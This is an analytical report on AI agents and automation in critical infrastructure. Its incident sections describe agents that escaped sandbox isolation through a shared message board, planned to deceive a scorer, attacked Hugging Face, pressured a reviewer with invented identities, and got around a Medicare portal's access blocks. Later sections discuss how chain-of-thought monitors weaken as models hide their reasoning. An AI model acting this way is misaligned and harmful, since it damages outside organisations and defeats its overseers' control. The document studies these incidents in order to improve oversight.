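A market circuit breaker automatically stops trading when prices cross a set limit, as CME's five-second pause did in 2010. It works without anyone first diagnosing why prices are falling. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a later rule that pauses trading when a price moves too far within a set time. When the rule stops a leading share-index contract, it also stops the other contracts in the group and the related options. This partly addresses the weakness of the 2010 pause, which left linked markets trading.

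A rate limit restricts how much of an activity can happen at once without stopping it. After its outage, AWS began adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit reduces the damage from false alarms but increases the damage from real failures. Suppose 100 servers share the traffic, 60 of them fail a health check by mistake, and the limit is 20. The limit keeps 80 servers in service instead of leaving 40 to do the work of 100. But if the 60 servers really are broken, 40 of the 80 that remain can't answer, so half of all requests fail until someone intervenes.

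Both methods work only if the activity can stop or slow safely. Traders can wait five seconds. The FAA could stop departures, but controllers still had to guide down about 3,500 aircraft that were already in the air. They did so safely because some radio and radar channels kept working.

Iberia's solar plants also show that a circuit breaker can protect its owner but harm others. When a plant disconnected, it protected its own equipment, roughly as CME's pause protected the futures market, but it made the voltage worse for the other plants. An operator that gives each AI agent an automatic cut-off would have to check what happens if twenty agents stop at once. An agent may also be able to work around its cut-off.

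### Correct actions on bad information

Most of these controllers acted correctly on the information they had, but the information was old or incomplete:

| Controller | What it did | What it didn't take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's clean-up | Deleted an old plan | DynamoDB had just begun to use that plan |
| Amazon's load balancers | Removed servers that failed a test | The servers were healthy but lacked network settings |
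| The 2010 sell program | Sold 9% of recent volume | Much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands |
| Solar plants in Spain | Disconnected at high voltage | Their departure would raise the voltage for others |
| Microsoft's failover software | Moved users off failed servers | The remaining servers couldn't carry the load |

More data would have helped with some of these outages. Amazon's clean-up process, for example, could have checked which plan was in use. But a solar plant with a perfect reading of its own voltage would still have disconnected, because the danger lay in what the other plants would do next. The plants needed different rules, such as a rule to stay connected through a brief voltage spike.

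Recovery was slow partly because people's tools relied on the systems that had failed. At AWS, engineers needed a temporary fix to restore internal tools before they could make further progress. Customers couldn't report problems either. The support website had moved to another region as planned, but a system that held account data returned invalid responses that locked legitimate users out. AWS had designed the website to handle a missing response from that system, but not an invalid one. In Spain and Portugal, telephone systems failed at power stations and local distribution companies while operators were trying to coordinate the restart. The panel recommended that they have communications that don't depend on public networks and can run for at least 24 hours.

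AI agents would add to these dependencies. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Microsoft's outage broke the connectors that feed data to OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services. A utility that planned to use an agent to restart its grid would need to host the agent, its model and its data on equipment that works in a blackout.

### What changes when the controller can reason

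Fixed-rule programs can't recognize unusual situations. Enactor B's clean-up deleted DynamoDB's last addresses like any other old plan. An AI agent with the same job might have checked before deleting them, just as the agents in Xia's experiments usually read independent meters even when they weren't required to. An agent could also have read Knight's 97 emails. Agents might well do better than the automation they replaced in failures like these, where a warning was available but nobody looked at it.

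But the same flexibility would make outages harder to investigate. AWS could reconstruct its outage step by step because each program followed a rule that engineers could read. An agent might delete a plan one day and keep it the next, depending on how it interpreted a message. When an Enactor couldn't update a record, it tried again. An agent might look for another way to make the update, which could repair the fault sooner or turn a local problem into a wider one. Post-mortems of fixed-rule software contain no evidence about which is more likely.

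The timings carry over better, because they depend on the infrastructure rather than on what controls it. If a fault removes voltage control from a region, a cascade may leave less than a minute to respond, whether the first error came from a person, a relay or an agent. Knight's loss per minute likewise depended on how fast the market accepted its orders.

### Successes leave no post-mortem

These cases can't show whether automation makes infrastructure more or less reliable overall. AWS's automation maintains hundreds of thousands of address records and recovers from a wide variety of faults, but nobody publishes an investigation when it replaces a broken machine correctly. Suppose a program makes a million updates a year with one serious failure, while people doing the same work would make a hundred small mistakes. Only the serious failure would lead to a public report, so automation would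 look worse in the published record even if it did less total harm. It might also do more total harm, since one serious failure can do more damage than a hundred small mistakes.

The same bias affects what is known about safeguards. The five-second pause of 2010 is well known because it happened during a crash. When a limit stops a faulty program after its first few orders, the event may be recorded only in a log. Knight's history shows what a company can lose by ignoring smaller events. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

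Grid operators could reduce the bias by studying small failures as well. The Iberian panel recommended that they investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation, to find wrong protection settings before a cascade exposes them. Utilities that use AI agents could likewise investigate every action that a safety gate blocks or a person reverses. With those records and a count of all the actions the agents took, utilities could calculate a failure rate, which they can't do from post-mortems alone.

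## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits

In three incidents from the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had allowed. Two incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, and the third while an agent was researching health spending. None of the agents was running infrastructure, and all of them lacked some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Only one of the incidents comes with a count of attempts as well as failures.

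### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no open access to the internet. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure their full ability.

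Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be used to reach the code. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Three outside researchers, from the AI evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did instead, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

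All the sandboxes fetched software from a shared internal server, and agents discovered they could leave messages for one another there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that the unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on this message board.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without attacking anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI hadn't set up that check and they could have just submitted the codes. A grid agent could make the same kind of mistake if it misunderstood how its operator measured performance. Impossible tasks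 also occur outside tests. In the four-agent example, the dispatch agent had no battery power left to meet demand on the hot evening.

An early member of the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents also risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Limiting each agent's running time would not have ended the project, since other agents could continue the work.

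The agents became interested in Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought its files might contain clues about the scorer. They found users' login details exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents attacked the company's systems from 11 to 13 July. They copied private code and data. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

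METR examined the agents' recorded reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Those that joined did so because it looked useful and because they tended to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Earlier reports had described the incident as innocent. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

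METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its count of messages, which comes from a stored copy of the board. The records of individual agents were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them. The researchers warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, although every fake METR found was a small test.

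### Eight days to an alert

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity before it reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from its report and METR's.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to a test in which agents are using the shared server as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test can continue. |
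| 5 July | After the server crashes, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes with a rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start new message boards. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity in its own systems. |
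| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack. |

The alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, and six days after the attack ended. It concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had found the attack itself, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

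When the company asked commercial AI models to help it investigate by analysing a log of more than 17,000 events, their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The company had to use a model on its own machines instead. A utility that relied on a commercial model to investigate an attack could have the same problem while its grid was still at risk.

An eight-day delay in detection matters most for changes that do no visible harm at first, because a grid operator would notice a blackout immediately. For example, an agent could raise the normal flow in the five-line city to 85 MW per line, which would do no harm until a line tripped. If one of the five lines trips once a month on average, the chance of a trip before the operator finds the change is 24% if finding it takes eight days and about 0.1% if it takes an hour. Finding the change after a line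 tripped would probably be too late, since the Iberian grid collapsed in less than a minute and a half.

Responders did not begin shutting down the tests until about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI could stop its tests without cutting off anyone's electricity, which might not be possible with agents that control a power grid.

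### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report*. Seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks across 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

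| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are not reliable failure rates. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs weren't fully independent, because an agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. The lack of incidents in the other five models' 44 runs is also weak evidence that those models are safe. If they misbehaved in one run in twenty, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing no incidents.

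AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, badly configured instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people online. But these mistakes don't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

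In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A person had to approve changes, so the agent used several invented identities to press the reviewer to accept the code. The reviewer refused. Human approval worked here, but AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup. If a utility's agent needed a dispatcher's approval, the dispatcher would have to be sure that messages supporting the request came from real colleagues.

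AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so the behaviour went unnoticed until general network monitoring detected it.

### The Medicare portal

Security staff found the problem within days in both July incidents, but an earlier breach in Australia went undetected for nearly two months. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

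The delay had several parts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs them from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November:

1. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
2. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later.
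3. The agency's security team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff checked that inbox only once a day.
4. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email, or about 93 days after it happened.

Better detection at OpenAI would have shortened only the first part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. In the five-line city, a change that went unnoticed for 84 days would have a 94% chance of coinciding with a line failure.

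Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A utility could likewise depend on another company to tell it that an outside agent had entered its systems. Its own logs would help only if someone checked them for this kind of intrusion.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

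People who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". The main reason for alarm is that the agents coordinated. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a working organisation within days, and most of those on the board joined an attack they recognised as wrong. AISI's agents also left help for one another. In a review of one training run, OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply as training went on, which suggests that the behaviour was not peculiar to one test.

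Critics blame the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's negligence and think that calling the agents "rogue" shifts the blame to software. There is plenty of evidence for this view too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had also given many agents the same login to the shared server, and the first message boards required only that login. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris Worm, an earlier experiment that escaped the lab.

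Some commentators suspected the developers of a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but this fits the Hugging Face case poorly because the victim discovered the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The UK incident came to light through a government body that doesn't sell AI models.

Negligence explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face and why the attack lasted so long, but not why so many of them joined in. Removing unnecessary credentials wasn't enough either. OpenAI stopped giving new agents the shared login on 5 and 6 July and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, but agents had a new message board by 8 July. The company says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although this monitoring also has limits.

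The two explanations suggest different remedies. Stricter isolation may be enough for a laboratory, which can test an agent without connecting it to anything valuable. It would help a utility much less, because an agent can't run a battery without a login that controls the battery. AISI's agents misused internet access that AISI had given them on purpose, without breaking out of their sandbox, which is closer to the position of an agent in a control room.

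Agents that control infrastructure would presumably have more safeguards than those under test. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers reduced its models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the incident, and on the same hacking test. Even if the result holds for other work, the benefit depends on how many agents are running, because one agent's discovery can spread to the rest. On 11 July, a single agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others soon joined in.

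If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past its limits, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds. Safeguards that made each agent 100 times less likely to succeed would cut this to 2%. But with 2 million agents, such as one for each home battery in a large region, the chance would return to 86%. The real odds are unknown. OpenAI's review covers billions of runs, so serious incidents may be very rare per run, but the company has already had to notify more than 100 organisations.

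## Studies of opacity: what overseers can and cannot see

The records of OpenAI's agents from July 2026 were too long for the outside investigators to read in full. A utility would have the same problem after an outage. Its staff need to predict what their agents will do, notice when something goes wrong, explain why it happened and decide who is responsible. Opacity can block each of these tasks. The table separates its sources into four layers, using the example of the hot evening when four agents left their region short of power.

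| Layer of opacity | What staff can't see that evening | Task it mainly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one model | Why the trading agent decided that the stored energy was worth selling | Predicting whether it will do the same in the next heatwave |
| Messages between agents | What a short code from the trading agent to the battery agent means | Noticing that the battery's energy is already committed |
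| Behaviour of the whole | How four sensible decisions combined into a shortage | Explaining the shortage |
| Across companies | What the neighbour's agent asked for, because its owner keeps the log | Assigning responsibility |

Removing one layer of opacity leaves the others in place. If engineers could see exactly how the trading agent reached its decision, they might learn that it sold because the price was high, but they wouldn't learn about the transformer from that.

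### Written reasoning as a window

The most practical way to inspect a language model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. A monitor, often another model, can read this text and alert staff to a harmful plan. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the July attack early depends on models continuing to write out their plans.

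Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring. Applied to the trading agent, they are:

1. The agent writes out its reasoning, and can't solve hard problems without doing so.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text matches the computation behind the decision. An agent that sold energy to raise its own revenue score doesn't write that it was helping the neighbour.
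4. The monitor recognises a harmful plan when the text contains one.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching the agent's actions does. If a monitor that sees only the sales catches 80 bad ones in 100, and a monitor that also reads the reasoning catches 82, the text adds little.

Recent evidence suggests that the first condition is weakening. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Davies and Bearman). OpenAI also wrote that the set of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

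Astra's design may be part of the cause. Press reports suggested that it can do more of its reasoning internally before writing anything, but OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed this. Training can also make a model harder to monitor without the developer meaning it to. Davies and Bearman cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide the intentions and keep the behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, which is training that rewards something other than what the developer wanted.

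Nobody outside the companies can say how large the decline is. Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each condition and checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five, and the companies mostly used their own private tests. A utility can't yet use these indicators to compare two models. It may also be unable to read the reasoning of the model it buys, because competitors could train their own models on the raw text, which gives developers a commercial reason to withhold it.

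If an agent writes that it plans to get around a limit, staff have a good reason to stop it. Finding nothing alarming in what it writes is much weaker evidence that it is safe, and by OpenAI's own account this evidence is weaker for Astra than for earlier models.

### Signals that agents invent

Agents built on language models normally write to one another in words, but learned controllers may develop their own signals when engineers train several of them together by trial and error and give them a communication channel but no vocabulary. This is called emergent communication.

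Darius and colleagues explain it partly through the Lewis signalling game, a model in which a sender and a receiver learn a code by trial and error. Suppose controller A can measure the temperature of a power line, controller B charges a battery, and both earn a reward if B stops charging when the line is hot. A can send only a 0 or a 1, and at first it chooses at random. If A happens to send 1 when the line is hot and B happens to stop, the reward makes both more likely to do the same next time. After enough rounds, 1 means "stop". The controllers could just as easily have settled on 0, and no document records which one they use.

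In experiments with simple games, agents have developed their own codes without instructions. Darius and colleagues cite work on two such games, Multi-Agent Pong and Collectors, in which each agent could see only part of the game and learned to send signals only when doing so clearly improved its results. In a study more relevant to power grids, controllers that judged for themselves when a message was necessary sent 30% to 40% fewer messages, while the voltage remained at least as stable as before. This is good engineering, since communication between distant sites costs money, but it also leaves an overseer with fewer messages to learn from.

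Researchers have tried to translate the signals that agents invent into English. According to Darius and colleagues, translation worked better when the agents had more varied tasks, but the software sometimes made up details. A fluent but wrong translation might be worse for a dispatcher than no translation.

Their grid scenario follows the consequences step by step:

1. Agents that manage local demand and solar power develop signals to keep the grid's frequency steady. The signals work well, and operators can't read them.
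2. The agents keep learning, so the signals keep changing. Security software that looks for departures from normal traffic no longer has a stable "normal" to compare with.
3. A small fault disrupts the signals, or an attacker learns them and sends false ones. The agents stop coordinating.
4. The disturbance spreads through the grid. Operators can't tell which signal failed, so the outage lasts longer.

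The evidence is strongest for step 1. Step 3 is plausible even without an attacker, because the codes that agents invent tend to fit the conditions of their training and can break after a small change, such as a new team member. But Darius and colleagues assembled the chain from separate studies and didn't simulate it. A utility could avoid much of the problem by using controllers that communicate in a fixed, documented format, if it accepted some loss of efficiency.

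Overseers would need more than readable messages. Investigators could follow how the agents on OpenAI's message board divided their work, but the company took eight days to detect what the agents had done.

### Finding the culprit in a failed team

Failure attribution means identifying which agent, and which of its steps, caused a team to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test for it called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failures by 127 agent teams answering questions that often required browsing the web or reading files. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers.

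The definition leaves a lot to judgement. On the hot evening, the trading agent's sale came first, and without it there would have been no shortage. But the sale wasn't a mistake when the agent made it. An investigator who excuses the sale could blame the maintenance agent for not checking the region's reserves, or the dispatch agent for relying on a battery without checking that it was free.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the models almost never found the right step. They were more useful for spotting patterns across failures. For one team, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

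Two studies report better results. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn each log into a map of which agent passed what to whom, and then to work backwards through the map from the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 new failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages each agent had received.

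| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all teams | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, automatically generated teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, team built by hand | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, Chen and colleagues' models had the correct answer to the original question, while Bakish and colleagues' models did not.

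Much of the progress came from newer models. Given the whole log at once but not the correct answer, GPT-4o found the right step in 13.5% of failures by the generated teams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found it in 46.4%, and the map added about nine percentage points. But the generated teams' logs have at most ten steps. On the hand-built team's logs, which run to 130 steps, the best method still missed the right step in seven out of ten cases. Four agents that each act once a minute would produce a longer log than that in an hour, at 240 steps.

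### When the experts disagree

Some of the low scores may come from flaws in the tests. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code first. A test that accepts only one answer would count one of them as wrong. When the researchers asked language models several times and accepted any step that an expert had marked, the models scored much higher.

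This is encouraging for engineers, who can fix three suspected faults as easily as one, but less helpful for a regulator or court that has to decide which company pays for a blackout. Even a complete log doesn't settle who is responsible, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), because the same log can support several explanations and sometimes none of the agents is at fault.

High scores can be misleading too. In some tests, researchers plant an error in a successful run so that they know exactly where it is. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such collection, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already score almost perfectly on them.

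Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a reason to doubt such scores. They trained a simple program on the words in each step. It read one step at a time, so it couldn't check a claim against earlier steps. It still found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the collection's systems, apparently because planted errors are worded differently from ordinary steps. In another collection, a similar program found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of those that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the agents' own. A utility buying a fault-tracing tool should ask how it performed on failures that nobody planted.

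### Evidence that nobody used

Agents often fail even when the relevant information is visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

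The typical error also started early, 18% of the way through the run, and became visible much later. The forecasting agent that misread 300 MW of solar power as 3,000 MW would fit this pattern. A meter reading of 300 MW might arrive a few minutes later and be available to every agent, but none would compare it with the forecast. Staff could not rely on an error message to alert them, since *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without one.

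Wang and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, for the annotation, so people need to check these percentages. Using a plain text search, they also found that in 45% of the failures by Who&When's hand-built team, the language model supplier's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's labels mostly identify other agents as the cause of these failures. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but an investigator who relied on the labels would never learn about the crash. After a blackout, a utility could spend weeks retraining an agent when the fault was in its supplier's filter.

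### MAST and its failure rates

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts failures by type rather than by the agent responsible. For the first version, expert annotators studied five agent frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The collection later grew to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled them. People labelled far fewer logs. Wang and colleagues describe a set of 19, each with three human annotators.

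The 14 kinds fall into three classes. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which describes a version with more than 200 logs. The grid examples are illustrations.

| Class | Share of failures | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | The maintenance agent's instructions don't tell it to check the region's reserves. |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | The public information agent misreads the report that Substation 7 is "stable". |
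| Verification | 21.3% | The dispatch agent reports the shortage as solved without checking the battery. |

The 21.3% in the last row is the share of failures that involve verification, not the chance that a team of grid agents fails to check its work. If one utility's agents failed once in 100 tasks and another's once in 100,000, verification problems could account for 21.3% of the failures at both.

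How often each fault appears also depends on the system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents, which investigate technical problems. Agents had wrongly approved faulty work in 66% of the failed runs with one model and in 94% with another. The fault also appeared in 14% and 50% of the successful runs, respectively, so finding it in a log doesn't prove that it caused a failure.

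Infrastructure also differs from the systems in MAST, which include teams that write software. A software team that restarts a conversation by mistake loses a few minutes, while a dispatch team that did so during the Iberian voltage rise would have lost the grid. Both events have the same weight in MAST. The systems it covers also lack protective relays and engineers on shift, which might catch errors that would make a software project fail. A utility can therefore use MAST as a list of faults to test for, but it would have to measure how often they occur in its own systems.

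Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models alone won't remove these failures, because capable members can still fail in a badly organised team. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion to support its own design, which uses redundancy and consensus. The lesson is reasonable for utilities too, although the common-cause calculation shows a limit to how much redundancy can help.

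### Logs that stay with their owners

A utility whose neighbours also used agents would rarely have records as complete as those in Chen and colleagues' study. When the researchers hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that in at least 21% of the original Who&When failures, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

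Suppose the neighbour's agent had asked to reserve the battery's energy "if available", but the region's trading agent recorded a firm sale. Going by its own log, each company could honestly blame the other, and only someone with both logs could find the misunderstanding. The experiment probably understates the problem, because its models could still read every agent's output, while a competitor might disclose only its bids and deliveries.

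If a third company supplies the model, it may hold part of the record. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to models' raw reasoning, which would help investigators as well as safety researchers. That access wouldn't include the messages between two utilities' agents.

### Does a grid operator need to understand its agents?

There is a good case that opacity matters less than it seems, because an operator doesn't need to know why a controller chose an action if every action it can take is safe. Suppose a battery can supply at most 10 MW, and engineers have confirmed that the grid can handle any output from 0 to 10 MW at any moment, including sudden changes. The battery's agent could then choose its output at random, which might be expensive but wouldn't cause a blackout. A safety gate extends the same idea to actions that are safe only in some conditions.

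The argument holds for one controller with a small range of actions, provided that the rest of the grid doesn't react in a way the tests didn't cover. It also depends on accurate data, as the tests of safety gates showed. Under those conditions, a physical limit protects better than reading the agent's reasoning, because it works even if the written reasoning is false.

Checking each controller separately is not enough when many act together. Suppose a grid can absorb a sudden change of 50 MW, and 20,000 home batteries may each charge at up to 5 kW. Any one battery is harmless, but if all of them start charging at full power after the same price signal, demand jumps by 100 MW, twice what the grid can absorb. Spain's solar plants failed in a similar way.

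The operator could respond by limiting the whole fleet to 50 MW. A fixed limit for each home would hold every battery to 2.5 kW and remove half the fleet's flexibility, even on days without danger. A coordinator could instead let some batteries charge at full power while others wait, but it would have to see and control every battery, including those that belong to other companies. Neither method requires anyone to understand an agent's reasons, so the counter-argument still holds for dangers that engineers can express as a limit on a total.

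Many dangers don't take that form. The hot evening's shortage came from a particular sequence of a sale, a repair and a plan, each of which was within its limits. Engineers could test for that sequence once they had thought of it, but they couldn't test every sequence, because 20 agents with ten possible actions each have 10²⁰ combinations, before counting the different orders. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update, and warn that a new model version can change how the whole team behaves. If each of the 20 agents received one update a month on its own schedule, the utility would have to retest the whole system about every day and a half.

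## Human approval and supervision: the evidence on operators

A utility can't test every combination of its agents' actions, so most proposals rely on a person to catch what the tests miss. That person needs enough time to decide, information that shows the problem, and the power to stop the action. They also have to notice that something is wrong, and experiments suggest this is harder than people might expect.

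### What each arrangement shows the operator

Besides keeping a human in the loop or on the loop, a utility can require approval only for actions above a risk threshold.

| Arrangement | What the operator sees | When | Power | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Every proposed action | Before it happens | Approve or refuse | The action waits |
| Human on the loop | Summary screens and alarms | During or after the action | Interrupt or override | The action goes ahead |
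| Approval above a threshold | Only the actions that the system rates as risky | Before those actions | Approve or refuse those actions | Risky actions wait and the rest go ahead |

None of these arrangements would reliably have prevented the shortage in the four-agent example. A human in the loop would have received separate requests to sell the stored energy, repair the transformer and cover the gap with the battery. Each request looks reasonable on its own, so to notice the conflict, the dispatcher would have had to remember the sale when the battery plan arrived an hour later. A human on the loop might have seen the battery draining, but stopping the discharge would have left the neighbour short instead. With a threshold, the system might not have requested approval at all, since each action was modest on its own.

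A threshold also depends on whatever calculates the risk. An agent that rates its own actions won't ask for help when it has misunderstood the situation. It can also stay below the threshold by splitting a large sale into small ones, as in the example of the 49 MW blocks.

Waiting for approval can also be unsafe, because a power line heading for an overload may overload before anyone answers the request. A utility that requires approval therefore has to decide in advance what the equipment does when no answer comes.

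### How long an operator has

Suppose an operator needs three minutes to notice a request, understand it and answer. The times below are rough engineering estimates, except the Spanish figure, which comes from the 2025 blackout.

| Task | Time available | Can a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection (disconnecting a faulty line) | Milliseconds to about a second | No. People choose the relay settings beforehand. |
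| Frequency control | Seconds to a few minutes | No. People set the reserves and watch. |
| Voltage emergency in Spain | 57 seconds from the start of the rise to the first large disconnection | No |
| Dispatch | Minutes to hours | Yes for a plan, but not for every small adjustment |
| Maintenance | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Planning new lines and power stations | Months to years | Yes, and several people can check |

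Three minutes is probably too little time for anyone who hasn't been following events. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on automated industrial plants and aircraft, reports that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has not prepared this way and must act on very little information.

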